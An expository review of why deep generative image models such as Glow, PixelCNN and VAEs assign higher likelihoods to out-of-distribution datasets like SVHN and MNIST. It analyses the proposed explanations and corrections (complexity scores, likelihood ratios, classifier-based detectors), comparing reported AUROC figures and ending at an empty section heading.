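In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a version of Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10 that was small enough for one GPU. The model averaged 3.386 bits per dimension on its training images, 3.464 on the CIFAR-10 test images and 2.389 on the SVHN test images.

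A gap of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits over the 3,072 values in an image. Under this model, a typical SVHN image is about 2³³⁰⁰ times as likely as a typical CIFAR-10 image. The whole histogram of SVHN likelihoods lies to the right of the CIFAR-10 histogram, so a few odd images can't be responsible for the gap.

The same architecture trained on SVHN gave the SVHN test images 2.057 bits per dimension. A model trained only on animals and vehicles therefore came within a third of a bit per dimension of one trained on tens of thousands of house numbers. Both figures are probably slightly low, because Xiao and colleagues found a surplus of easy images in the SVHN test set.

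Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal when they trained on Fashion-MNIST and tested on MNIST, and when they trained on CelebA (celebrity portraits) and tested on SVHN. A flow trained on ImageNet gave higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and, by a wide margin, SVHN than to ImageNet. Choi and Jang independently reported the reversal in the same year for Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN.

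### Checks on the model

A fault in Glow could have caused this result, so Nalisnick and colleagues tried two other kinds of density model. A PixelCNN predicts each pixel value from the values before it in a fixed order. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses the image into a short code and reconstructs it, which yields a lower bound on the log-likelihood. Both models gave SVHN higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10. Xiao, Yan and Amit repeated the experiment with all three kinds of model in *Likelihood Regret* (2020) and reported the averages.

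| Images (bits per dimension, models trained on CIFAR-10) | Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues | Glow, Xiao, Yan and Amit | PixelCNN, Xiao, Yan and Amit | VAE, Xiao, Yan and Amit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test | 3.46 | 4.05 | 3.57 | 4.12 |
| SVHN test | 2.39 | 2.65 | 2.39 | 3.63 |
| A single flat colour | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 2.49 |
| Random noise | 15.77 | 9.38 | 10.17 | 5.98 |

The values differ between the two Glow models, but the order of the rows is the same in every column. The values for the datasets are closest together under the VAE. Xiao, Yan and Amit think this is because the VAE's short code leaves out part of the image, while the other two models account for every pixel.

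Likelihood is far worse than chance as a detector on this test. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, measured an AUROC of 0.055 for Glow and 0.060 for RealNVP, an older flow. Both models gave the SVHN image a higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 image in about 94% of random pairs. Eight years of better models have not changed the result much. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, got an AUROC of 0.105 with a recent type of flow that gradually moves noise towards an image along a path that a network has learned.

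Likelihood works very well when the model is trained on SVHN and CIFAR-10 is the out-of-distribution set. Kirichenko and colleagues report 0.991 for Glow and 0.984 for RealNVP, and Bomatter and colleagues report 0.980. An explanation therefore has to account for SVHN images getting higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images whichever dataset the model was trained on.

Someone who knew this in advance could reverse the sign of the score and turn 0.055 into 0.945, but the reversed detector would then score random noise as the most in-distribution input.

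Nalisnick and colleagues looked next at where in the flow the extra likelihood arises. A flow passes an image x through a chain of invertible steps f and produces a list of numbers z, as long as the image, which for training images should look like Gaussian noise. The log-likelihood has two parts:

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The first part measures how likely z is under the Gaussian. The second, the volume term, measures how strongly f stretches the space around x. On the first part alone, SVHN scored slightly below CIFAR-10, as out-of-distribution data should. But the volume term was much higher for SVHN, which gave it the higher overall likelihood.

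In the ordinary Glow, the volume term makes SVHN likelier than the CIFAR-10 training images. SVHN also came out likelier in a version of Glow trained with a volume term that is the same for every image and so cannot favour any of them.

Stopping the training early would not help either, because SVHN had the lower bits per dimension at every plotted point. Averaging the likelihoods of an ensemble of five Glows also left the histograms almost unchanged. WAIC is an ensemble score that also penalises images on which the models disagree. Its inventors reported an AUROC of 1.000 on CIFAR-10→SVHN, but Bomatter and colleagues got 0.332 with five of their own flows.

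### Smaller variance, higher likelihood

The explanation that Nalisnick and colleagues offer starts from the shape of the log-density. Near a point x₀ any smooth log-density is approximately a quadratic function:

log p(x) ≈ log p(x₀) + gᵀ(x − x₀) + ½ (x − x₀)ᵀ H (x − x₀)

Here g is the gradient at x₀, and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the log-density curves. Suppose both datasets have the same mean image and take that as x₀. Averaged over either dataset, the gradient term vanishes and the last term becomes ½ Tr(HΣ), where Σ is the dataset's covariance matrix and Tr adds up the diagonal. Subtracting the CIFAR-10 average from the SVHN average leaves

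gap ≈ ½ Tr( H (Σ_SVHN − Σ_CIFAR) )

If the log-density curves downwards from the mean, likelihood falls as images get farther from the mean, and it falls less for the dataset whose images lie closer to it.

For the constant-volume Glow they work this out further. They assume the covariance matrices are diagonal, which means ignoring all correlation between pixels. The curvature then reduces to one number per colour channel, −α_c²/σ², where α_c depends on the network's weights and σ² is the variance of the Gaussian noise. What remains is to add up the variances of all 1,024 pixel positions in each channel, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. For SVHN the sums are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6, and for CIFAR-10 they are 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1. So

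gap ≈ −(1/2σ²) · [ α₁²(49.6 − 61.9) + α₂²(52.7 − 59.2) + α₃²(53.6 − 68.1) ]

= (1/2σ²) · [ 12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃² ]

Squares are never negative, so the gap favours SVHN whatever the weights are. That would explain why ensembles and early stopping made no difference. It would also explain why the order is correct when the flow is trained on SVHN, since the training set enters only through the weights. In the paper's words, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance. The other colour datasets fit this explanation too. ImageNet has the largest variance, and a flow trained on it gives ImageNet images lower likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images.

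If this is right, lowering an image's contrast should raise its likelihood. Moving all pixel values towards 128, the middle of the range, did raise the likelihoods of both the CIFAR-10 and the SVHN images.

They call the approximation crude, and some of its assumptions are rough. The means are only loosely equal. The largest difference at any position is just under 38 of the 256 brightness levels, while the standard deviation of a typical pixel value is around 60. The derivation also leaves out how the flow's shifts depend on other pixels. The greatest weakness is probably the diagonal covariance, because neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated.

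### How much of the gap contrast can explain

The formula gives the sign of the gap but not its size, which depends on the unknown α's. A simple model gives an idea of the size. (This arithmetic is the author's own and does not come from Nalisnick and colleagues.) Take a density model that treats each pixel value as an independent Gaussian with CIFAR-10's mean and variance. With equal means, the advantage of SVHN in bits per value is

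(1 − v_SVHN / v_CIFAR) / (2 ln 2)

where v is the variance. The variance ratios in the three channels are 0.80, 0.89 and 0.79. The formula gives an average of about 0.13 bits per dimension, or 385 bits per image, when Glow's gap was 1.075 bits per dimension and 3,300 bits per image. Any difference between the means would make the prediction smaller still.

No adjustment of the variances could produce a gap of 1.075 bits per dimension in this model. If SVHN consisted only of copies of the mean image, its average log-likelihood would exceed CIFAR-10's by only 1/(2 ln 2), about 0.72 bits per dimension. The same limit applies to a Gaussian that includes all the correlations between CIFAR-10's pixels. To reach 1.075 bits, a model has to adapt its predictions to each image, with less uncertainty in some places than in others.

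A comparison of two artificial datasets is even stronger evidence against variance as the main cause. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) made one set of images in which every pixel value is random and another in which each image is a single random colour. In both sets, each pixel value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 255, so the means and variances are identical. On the scale used above, the variances of a channel sum to about 85, more than for CIFAR-10. The diagonal version of the variance account therefore predicts that the two sets will have the same likelihood, and that it will be lower than CIFAR-10's.

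A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 1.000 when the novel set was images of random pixels, and 0.024 when it was images of a single flat colour. The two sets differ only in whether the pixels within an image are the same colour.

### Predicting pixels from their neighbours

Kirichenko and colleagues explain how a flow exploits such agreement. RealNVP and Glow consist largely of coupling layers. Each layer leaves one part of the image, x_id, as it is, and a small network uses that part to compute a shift t and a scale s for the rest:

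y = (x_change + t(x_id)) · exp(s(x_id))

The volume term grows by the sum of the s values, so training favours a large s. But a large s also magnifies whatever remains of x_change after the shift, and large values are unlikely under a Gaussian. A large s therefore raises the likelihood only where the shift almost cancels the pixel, which means the network can predict the pixel from the part of the input it receives.

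For a single pixel, if an error e remains after the shift, the layer contributes s − ½e²·exp(2s) to the log-likelihood, apart from a constant. This is largest when exp(s) = 1/|e|, where it equals −log|e| − ½, so halving the error adds log 2, or one bit. If we treat one layer as the whole flow, a typical prediction error a little under half of CIFAR-10's is enough to explain SVHN's lead of 1.075 bits. That is plausible because SVHN images are enlarged, blurry crops of a digit on a plain background.

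In the standard flow design, the pixels to predict and the pixels given alternate in a checkerboard pattern, so each missing pixel has known neighbours on all sides. The simplest prediction rule, that a pixel surrounded by black is black, works for a house number in SVHN as well as for a ship in CIFAR-10. When Kirichenko and colleagues plotted the outputs of the coupling layers, the scale output s was largest in backgrounds and large patches of one colour. Their flows also predicted missing pixels about as well in images from unfamiliar datasets as in images from the training dataset.

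This also means that the greying experiment cannot distinguish between the two accounts. Pulling all pixel values halfway to 128 halves both the overall contrast and the differences between neighbouring pixels, so either account would predict the rise in likelihood. Blurring is more informative because it removes fine detail and leaves most of the overall contrast.

Bomatter and colleagues tested their flow on CIFAR-10-C, which contains the CIFAR-10 test photographs with 19 kinds of artificial damage. With the damaged photographs as the novel set, likelihood had an AUROC of 0.20 for Gaussian blur, 0.26 for an out-of-focus effect, 0.19 for reduced contrast and 1.00 for four kinds of added noise. The result for Gaussian blur means that the model assigned the blurred photograph a higher likelihood in about 80% of random pairs of one blurred and one undamaged photograph. Since blurring doesn't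 change what a photograph shows, most of the reversal can occur without a change of subject. Neither their flow nor a PixelCNN has coupling layers, so these layers are only one way a model can come to assign higher likelihood to smooth images.

*On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (2021) provides further support. It compares a full model, which predicts each pixel from all earlier ones, with a local model, which uses only the earlier pixels nearby. On CIFAR-10 test images, the full model was better by only 0.13 bits per dimension, about an eighth of the gap that Glow showed between CIFAR-10 and SVHN. That difference reflects everything the full model learned from beyond the neighbourhood, including anything about the shapes of animals and vehicles. On novel images, the local model gave higher likelihoods. Widening its neighbourhood improved its performance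 on familiar images and worsened it on novel ones, but a neighbourhood that was too small made the model poor overall.

If flows fail because they rely on neighbouring pixels, limiting their access to those pixels should help. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with flows trained on CelebA, not CIFAR-10, and used SVHN as the out-of-distribution set. In one experiment they hid larger blocks of the image from each layer, and in another they added a narrow bottleneck to each layer's network so that it could not carry much detail. Both changes raised the likelihood of CelebA relative to SVHN, but SVHN's remained slightly higher. With Fashion-MNIST as the training set and MNIST as the out-of-distribution set, the bottleneck gave Fashion-MNIST the higher likelihood. One obstacle to hiding pixels was that layers could pass information to each other. A layer that received only the top half of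 an image encoded information about it in the bottom half, and a later layer used that information to predict the top half almost perfectly.

The flow can separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN when it is trained to do so. In another of their experiments, they trained RealNVP to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 images and lower that of SVHN images, and the two likelihood histograms moved clearly apart. But this flow still gave CelebA portraits about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10 photographs, so it had learned to reject SVHN's house numbers rather than unfamiliar images in general.

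They also trained a RealNVP on image features instead of pixels. An EfficientNet classifier trained on ImageNet turned each CIFAR-10 image into 1,792 numbers, and the RealNVP learned the distribution of these. Its AUROC on SVHN was 0.733, up from 0.060 with pixels. This is still well below the softmax baseline's 0.915, and the method depends on a network already trained on labelled photographs of animals and vehicles. Detection was almost perfect when the RealNVP was trained on SVHN or CelebA features instead.

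### Likelihood follows compressed size

Serrà and colleagues compared the likelihoods that a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 assigned to many datasets. Flat-colour images had the highest likelihoods, followed by Omniglot, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which have large black backgrounds. Random pixels had the lowest, and traffic signs and TinyImageNet photographs were the next lowest. Simpler images seemed to have higher likelihoods.

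To measure simplicity they used lossless image compression, which reproduces every pixel exactly:

L(x) = (size of the compressed image in bits) / D

They discarded the file headers and tried three formats: PNG, JPEG2000 and the newer FLIF. Across all their datasets, the correlation between L and the log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10, and between −0.75 and −0.78 for models trained on Fashion-MNIST. The artificial sets at the two extremes must have strengthened these correlations, so they don't show how strongly L and the log-likelihood correlate among ordinary photographs.

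In their controlled experiment, they took images of random pixels, averaged the pixels in blocks of 2×2, 4×4 and so on up to 32×32, and enlarged the result to full size without smoothing. The likelihood rose at every step. They attribute the rise to lower complexity because only the block size had changed. But averaging four independent pixels also halves their standard deviation, so the images lost contrast as they became simpler. The comparison of flat colours with random pixels is better evidence, because individual pixel values have the same spread in both sets.

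The reversal on CIFAR-10→SVHN appears even without a trained model. Using compressed PNG size as the novelty score gave an AUROC of 0.077, almost the same as the 0.083 from Glow's likelihood.

If the score is reversed so that a smaller file counts as more novel, PNG size has an AUROC of 0.923, so a detector can do well on this test without recognising any object. This is the network-free control that the classifier results lacked, and it slightly beats the softmax baseline. However, choosing this direction requires knowing that SVHN images compress well, and the comparison doesn't prove that the classifiers respond to smoothness.

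### Correcting for compressed size

If simple images get too much likelihood, the obvious correction is to subtract what their simplicity earns them. The score of Serrà and colleagues is

S(x) = −log₂ p(x)/D − L(x)

with higher values meaning more novel. Take a photograph that needs 3.5 bits per dimension under the model and 5 as a compressed file, and a house number that needs 2.4 and 3.2 (invented figures). Their scores are −1.5 and −0.8, so the house number now counts as more novel, although the model finds it likelier. The model improves on the general-purpose compressor by more for the kind of image it trained on. In statistical terms S is a likelihood ratio, with the compressor as the second model.

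The correction reversed the result for SVHN, by an amount that depended on the file format.

| AUROC on CIFAR-10→SVHN | Glow | PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood alone | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Corrected with PNG | 0.787 | 0.787 |
| Corrected with FLIF | 0.950 | 0.929 |
| Corrected with JPEG2000 | 0.974 | 0.965 |

Serrà and colleagues present the FLIF figures as their main result and suggest that better compressors and larger models make the score more reliable. This pair offers little evidence for either claim. FLIF almost always made the smallest files, but JPEG2000 did better on SVHN. They list AUROCs of 0.765, 0.783 and 0.950 for three Glows of increasing size, all supposedly with PNG, but the last figure is the FLIF result from the table above, as are the largest model's figures for most of the other datasets. With the PNG value of 0.787 instead, model size makes little difference. Bomatter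 and colleagues got 0.782 when they reran the test with PNG and their own flow, which also suggests that 0.787 is the right number.

The high scores are also slightly inflated because Serrà and colleagues compared the novel sets with CIFAR-10's training images instead of its test images. Compared with the training images in the same way, the CIFAR-10 test images had an AUROC of 0.618 with Glow and FLIF, while a detector that treated them as familiar would score 0.5. With PixelCNN++ they had an AUROC of 0.514, so its score of 0.929 on SVHN is more reliable than Glow's.

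The correction's success elsewhere depends on the model and the pair. Xiao, Yan and Amit applied it to a VAE and got 0.912 on SVHN with PNG, but only 0.032 on random noise, which likelihood alone had detected perfectly. Their VAE assigns noise 5.98 bits per dimension, not far above the 4.12 it assigns photographs, but noise produces very large files, so subtracting the file size makes noise look like the most familiar input.

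Bomatter and colleagues tested the correction in directions that Serrà and colleagues had not tried. Compared with likelihood alone, it lowered the AUROC from 0.980 to 0.729 on SVHN→CIFAR-10 and from 0.179 to 0.077 on CelebA→SVHN. A score that improves detection on CIFAR-10→SVHN can therefore worsen it on the reverse test and on a test that looks similar.

Brightness also affects detection, even with scores designed to get round the problem. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) describes models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN images at 0.2 to 1.8 times their normal brightness. One likelihood-ratio score has an AUROC of 0.947 at normal brightness, 0.995 on the darkest images and 0.312 on the brightest. The paper's own score, ROSE, varies less, from 0.807 to 0.965. The digits stay the same, so a result at normal brightness partly reflects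 how bright the SVHN images happen to be.

Bomatter and colleagues run the image back through the flow to the noise it would have come from, and they test that noise instead of using the likelihood. The test is whether the resulting 3,072 numbers could be independent draws from a Gaussian distribution, with one statistic for their overall distribution and another for repeating patterns. On CIFAR-10→SVHN this gives an AUROC of 0.946, and many house numbers leave a visible checkerboard in what should be structureless noise. Large patches of plain background also leave traces, in CIFAR-10 photographs as well as in house numbers, so some of the images the method flags as most novel are ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs.

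## MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, in both directions

Training on Fashion-MNIST and testing on MNIST is the greyscale counterpart of training on CIFAR-10 and testing on SVHN. A density model trained on Fashion-MNIST's pictures of clothes, shoes and bags assigns higher likelihoods to MNIST's handwritten digits than to those pictures. The problem disappears when the datasets swap roles. Because the images are small and have mostly black backgrounds, it is easier to find out what affects a model's likelihoods than with colour photographs.

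### What the shared format leaves different

Xiao and colleagues built Fashion-MNIST as a drop-in replacement for MNIST that would be harder to classify. In their comparison, a support vector machine (a kind of classifier older than deep learning) correctly labels 97.3% of MNIST test images but only 89.7% of Fashion-MNIST test images with the same settings.

Fashion-MNIST's images come from Zalando's 51×73-pixel thumbnails, which show each product from the front on a nearly white background. A program trimmed the empty margins, shrank each picture until its longest edge was 28 pixels, sharpened the outlines, centred the product and inverted the brightness. The inversion gave the images a black background like MNIST's and turned dark garments bright, but no step was meant to make the clothes look like digits. The dataset leaves out white products because they hardly stood out from the original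 background.

The two datasets differ most obviously in how much of each image is black. An MNIST digit fits into a 20×20 box, so at least 384 of the image's 784 pixels (49%) are black, not counting the empty space inside the box. A Fashion-MNIST product usually reaches two opposite edges of the frame, and a shirt or a bag fills much of the area in between. Grey occurs mainly along the edges of the strokes in a digit, whereas a photographed garment has grey folds, prints and shading over its whole surface.

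MNIST digits normally leave the border of the image black, while Fashion-MNIST products normally touch it in at least two places. A rule that checks only the border should therefore separate the datasets nearly perfectly in either direction. Many of the detectors below do far worse, so they evidently make little use of the border.

### Likelihood in both directions

Nalisnick and colleagues trained a Glow model on Fashion-MNIST and measured the following averages. The last column shows each average multiplied by 784, the number of pixels in an image.

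| Images | Bits per dimension | Bits per image |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST training | 2.902 | 2,275 |
| Fashion-MNIST test | 2.958 | 2,319 |
| MNIST test | 1.833 | 1,437 |
| All black | 0.339 | 266 |
| Random pixels | 8.686 | 6,810 |

MNIST images take 1.125 fewer bits per dimension to encode than Fashion-MNIST images, a slightly larger difference than the 1.075 fewer bits that SVHN takes compared with CIFAR-10. The histograms show the whole MNIST distribution shifted towards higher likelihoods, and a PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder gave the same result.

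Glow trained on MNIST encodes the MNIST test images at 1.262 bits per dimension. Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST uses 0.571 more bits per dimension on the same images, or nearly 450 more bits per image, because it was not trained on digits. That is a large increase, but the Fashion-MNIST model still encodes digits in fewer bits per dimension than clothes, and that gap is about twice as large.

When trained on MNIST, Glow correctly assigns lower likelihoods to Fashion-MNIST images than to digits. As with SVHN and CIFAR-10, this result is weak evidence that the model's likelihoods distinguish its training data from other data, because Glow assigns higher likelihoods to digits whichever of the two datasets it is trained on.

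The variance argument from the colour datasets applies less well here, because it assumes that both datasets have the same average image. Clothes extend further from the middle of the frame than digits do, so their average images differ.

### The case against black pixels

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, came to the problem from genetics. They trained a density model on short stretches of DNA from ten groups of bacteria and tested it on groups that biologists discovered later. The model's likelihood separated the old groups from the new ones with an AUROC of only 0.626. The likelihood depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a sequence, which varies widely among bacteria and is little help in telling whether a group is new.

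In "Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection", Ren et al. suspected that black pixels affect the likelihood of images as the bases G and C affect the likelihood of DNA sequences. They trained a PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN, on Fashion-MNIST. It averaged 2.92 bits per dimension on clothes and 1.64 on digits, and likelihood had an AUROC of 0.089 for detecting MNIST as out-of-distribution. The correlation between an image's log-likelihood and its share of black pixels was 0.85.

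That correlation could come from something that accompanies black pixels, such as having fewer edges. Two other observations strengthen the case. The likeliest images within Fashion-MNIST were mostly sandals, and the likeliest within MNIST were mostly 1s, so the pattern also holds inside each dataset. Because a PixelCNN++ predicts one pixel at a time, Ren and colleagues could also map how much each pixel contributes to the likelihood, and background pixels dominated the maps of both datasets. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection in Machine Learning Models*, a less technical account, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2019) explain that MNIST scores higher because "it simply has a lot more background pixels".

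The Glow figures allow a rough check of whether this can account for the size of the gap. (The calculation is not in any of these papers.) Suppose every black pixel costs 0.339 bits, as in the all-black image, and every other pixel costs the same in a digit as in a garment. The averages then require an MNIST image to have

(1.833 − 0.339) / (2.958 − 0.339) ≈ 0.57

times as many non-black pixels as a Fashion-MNIST image. For thin strokes against shirts and bags, that is easy to believe. If the true proportion is lower still, each digit pixel must cost more than a garment pixel, as one would expect of unfamiliar shapes.

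Large uniform areas probably don't have to be black to raise the likelihood, since Glow trained on CIFAR-10 gave its highest likelihoods to flat mid-grey images. In MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, nearly all such areas happen to be black.

### Taking the background out

The remedy of Ren and colleagues treats an image as a background part x_B and a semantic part x_S, which contains the patterns specific to the training data. If the two parts are independent, the likelihood is a product:

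p(x) = p(x_B) · p(x_S)

The training images don't have labels showing which pixels are background, so Ren and colleagues train a second model, p₀, intended to learn only the background. It has the same architecture and training images as the original model, but before training, they replace each pixel, with probability μ, by a random value from 0 to 255. At μ = 0.3 this changes about 235 of the 784 pixels. The noise destroys most of the detail in a shirt but leaves a large black area mostly black. An optional penalty on the size of the weights, with strength λ, further limits what the second model can memorise.

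The score is the log of the likelihood ratio:

LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

A low value marks an image as novel. If both models capture the background equally well, the x_B terms cancel and leave

LLR(x) ≈ log p(x_S) − log p₀(x_S)

Suppose the full model encodes a shirt in 2,300 bits and a digit in 1,400, while the background model encodes them in 2,600 and 1,410 (invented figures). The log-likelihood ratio is 300 bits for the shirt and 10 for the digit, so the digit counts as more novel by this measure, even though the full model assigns it a much higher likelihood.

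On Fashion-MNIST→MNIST, the AUROC rose from 0.089 to 0.994, averaged over ten training runs. Without the penalty on the weights, it rose to 0.973. The ratios for the digits clustered around zero, while those for the clothes were mostly positive.

The derivation's weak point is its assumption that the background cancels. A reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, the conference that published the paper, asked whether Ren and colleagues had simply assumed this. Serrà and colleagues list it among the extra conditions that their own compression-based correction avoids.

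The assumption would be false for ideal models. With μ = 0.3, a pixel in a black area stays black about 70% of the time after perturbation, so a perfect background model would need 0.51 bits to encode a black pixel there, while a perfect model of clean images would need almost none. The 384 black pixels around a digit's box would then raise the digit's ratio by nearly 200 bits and make it look familiar. The observed ratios near zero mean that the trained models fall short of this ideal, or that the strokes lower the ratio by about as much as the background raises it. The pixel maps support the first explanation because they show the background contributing little to the ratio.

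### What the ratio responds to

A digit could get a low ratio because what the full model learned about clothes doesn't help predict digits, in which case the low ratio would reflect novelty. But it could also get a low ratio because it has few object pixels, since the ratio is a sum over only those pixels if the background cancels. Suppose the full model gains half a bit on every object pixel, whatever the object. A shirt with 400 object pixels then gets a ratio of 200 bits, and a digit with 100 gets 50. The digit would count as novel only because it is thin, so the ratio would have the opposite bias to the original one.

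The clothes at the two extremes mostly fit both readings. Ren and colleagues found the highest ratios among typical shirts and bags, which are large filled shapes as well as ordinary products. The lowest were among rare designs, such as striped dresses and high-strapped sandals. Thinness could explain the low ratios of the sandals but not of the dresses, so unusual patterns must matter to some extent.

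The notMNIST letters are more informative. Ren and colleagues used them to choose μ and λ, and kept MNIST for the final test. They also tried choosing μ and λ without any novel dataset, using images of clothes with 2% of the pixels randomised in place of novel images. The two choices gave very different results on letters and digits.

| How they chose the settings | μ | λ | AUROC on notMNIST | AUROC on MNIST |
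|---|---|---|---|---|
| With notMNIST letters | 0.3 | 100 | 0.798 | 0.996 |
| With slightly randomised clothes | 0.1 | 100 | 0.414 | 0.958 |

With the second choice of settings, the detector finds nearly all the handwritten digits but does worse than chance on printed letters, although both are equally foreign to a model trained on clothes. Six of the nine combinations that Ren and colleagues tried on notMNIST scored below 0.5. Letters from a font file are often thick and fill more of the frame than handwriting, so a score that penalises thin shapes would produce this pattern, while a general detector of unfamiliar content would not.

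The method corrects for more than black pixels. On CIFAR-10→SVHN, where backgrounds come in every colour, it raised the AUROC of a PixelCNN++ from 0.095 to 0.93. The second model learns whatever survives random noise, which may include smooth areas of any shade. On the DNA data the gain was much smaller, from 0.626 to 0.755, and Ren and Lakshminarayanan say that this is not accurate enough for practical use. The new groups of bacteria sit among the old ones on the same family tree, so the problem is still hard after the background statistic is removed, whereas in Fashion-MNIST→MNIST the remaining problem is easy.

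Ren and colleagues did not compare their method with the obvious control, ranking images by their number of black pixels, with more black counting as more novel. Reversing the sign of the likelihood would already give 0.911, so the ratio's advantage over a well-chosen pixel statistic is likely to be far smaller than the jump from 0.089 to 0.994.

The 0.994 may also be hard to reproduce. *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) reports a failed attempt using the code Ren and colleagues released, but draws no conclusion about whether the figure is valid. Ren and colleagues got 0.936 when they rescaled the pixel values to between −1 and 1 before training. The method introduced in *Multiscale Score Matching* measures how steeply the log-density changes around an image at several noise levels. It reached at most 0.826 on this test, less than on the paper's colour datasets.

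### Classifiers trained on clothes

Ren and colleagues ran classifier-based detectors on the same test, using a small convolutional network that labels 92.3% of Fashion-MNIST test images correctly. For CIFAR-10→SVHN, they used a 20-layer ResNet with 91.1% accuracy. The table gives the mean AUROC for each, with their density models for comparison.

| Score | Fashion-MNIST→MNIST | CIFAR-10→SVHN |
|---|---|---|
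| Likelihood | 0.089 | 0.095 |
| WAIC, five density models | 0.221 | 0.146 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.994 | 0.930 |
| Softmax baseline | 0.734 | 0.910 |
| ODIN | 0.752 | 0.938 |
| Ensemble of 20 classifiers | 0.857 | 0.946 |
| Classifier with an extra class for perturbed images | 0.877 | 0.923 |
| Mahalanobis distance, last layer | 0.942 | 0.728 |

The softmax baseline does much worse with the Fashion-MNIST classifier than with the MNIST one. The two networks are about equally accurate, so uncertainty about familiar images, which helped explain the poor scores of CIFAR-100 classifiers, cannot explain the gap. More probably, the Fashion-MNIST network is too confident about digits. A 1 is a narrow upright shape, like a pair of trousers, and a network trained only to distinguish ten kinds of product may need little more than that shape to confidently label the digit as trousers.

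The features seem to contain information that the probabilities lose, since the Mahalanobis distance scores 0.942 on the same network. Its poor result on CIFAR-10→SVHN is less certain, because the standard error is 0.108 and Park and colleagues got 0.912 on that test with a different ResNet.

Ren and colleagues trained a classifier to tell clean images of clothes from ones with randomised pixels, hoping that it would also reject digits. Its AUROC on MNIST was 0.455, about the same as guessing. The classifier had learned only to detect randomised pixels, and digits contain none, so they counted as clean.

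### Shoes and digits

In another experiment, the novel images that look more like the training data were easier to detect. Sjögren and Trygg (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Example Detection in Deep Neural Networks Using Distance to Modelled Embedding*, removed the three classes of shoe (sandals, sneakers and ankle boots) from Fashion-MNIST and trained a small convolutional network on the other seven classes. It reached 90.2% test accuracy. They then used the shoes as one novel set and the MNIST digits as another.

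Their detector, DIME, assumes that the features of familiar images lie close to a flat surface in feature space. It finds the main directions in which the training features extend, keeps enough of them to account for 99% of the variance, and stores them as the columns of a matrix V. The novelty score is the distance from an image's features to that surface:

DIME(x) = ‖ f(x) − V Vᵀ f(x) ‖

Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, DIME ignores unusual values within those main directions. Sjögren and Trygg compared DIME with several versions of the Mahalanobis distance, the softmax baseline and MC-dropout.

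Most of the distance-based scores had an average precision above 0.95 on the shoes, but only between 0.61 and 0.73 on the digits. To a person, a sneaker has more in common with a shirt than a handwritten 7 does. The sneaker and shirt images have the same photographic shading, went through the same conversion program and come from the same shop.

The gap between the two figures is hard to interpret exactly because Sjögren and Trygg do not give the chance levels. If they used the whole test sets and treated novel images as the positives, chance would be 30% for the 3,000 shoes against 7,000 familiar images, and 59% for the 10,000 digits against the same familiar images. The scores on digits would be only slightly better than chance. With the familiar images as positives, chance would be 70% for the shoes and 41% for the digits, and the detectors would look more useful on MNIST, though they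 found the shoes easily in either case.

The black background may be responsible here too. Sjögren and Trygg took the output of the network's second convolutional block, which describes each small patch of the image, and averaged it over all positions. If a share b of the patches is entirely black, the result is

f(x) = b · f_black + (1 − b) · f_object

Every training image contains some black patches, so f_black should lie close to the surface that DIME fits. The distance of the whole image is then roughly (1 − b) times the distance of the object alone. If 80% of a digit's patches are black, averaging would leave only a fifth of the distance that its strokes produce, however strange they are. A sneaker that covers half the frame would keep half of its distance. Sjögren and Trygg did not test this, but repeating the experiment without the all-black patches would show whether it is correct.

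Digits are not difficult for all distance scores. The Mahalanobis distance of Ren and colleagues, computed from the last layer of a network trained on all ten classes, had an average precision of 0.928 on MNIST. Chance was 0.5, since the test used equal numbers of familiar and novel images. Whether digits look close to clothes seems to depend on which features are measured.

Some methods, though not DIME, also failed on artificial noise. On Fashion-MNIST, the two Mahalanobis scores that measure distance from class averages missed the noise images completely. The softmax baseline and MC-dropout failed on noise in which each pixel is randomly black or white.

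### Classifiers trained on digits

In MNIST→Fashion-MNIST the familiar images are easier to classify, which should help any score based on confidence, as in SVHN→CIFAR-10. But a network trained on digits might be just as confident about a shirt. In *Out-of-distribution Detection with Boundary Aware Learning*, Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on MNIST with just two features before the logits, so that they could plot the whole feature space. The digits occupied a few narrow regions, but the network was highly confident almost everywhere else too.

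This follows from how a classifier computes its logits, as weighted sums of the features plus constants. Ignoring the constants, doubling all the features doubles every difference between logits. Scaling up the features therefore pushes the top probability toward 100%, even when they are far from those of any digit. A shirt has far more bright pixels than any digit, so it could well produce unusually large features and a confident answer.

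A normal network has far more than two features, and the drawing does not show where Fashion-MNIST images would fall. But if they fall far from the digits, a distance-based score should detect them more reliably than the softmax baseline, because distance keeps growing in the empty regions where softmax confidence approaches its maximum.

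## What it shows when novel images get higher likelihood

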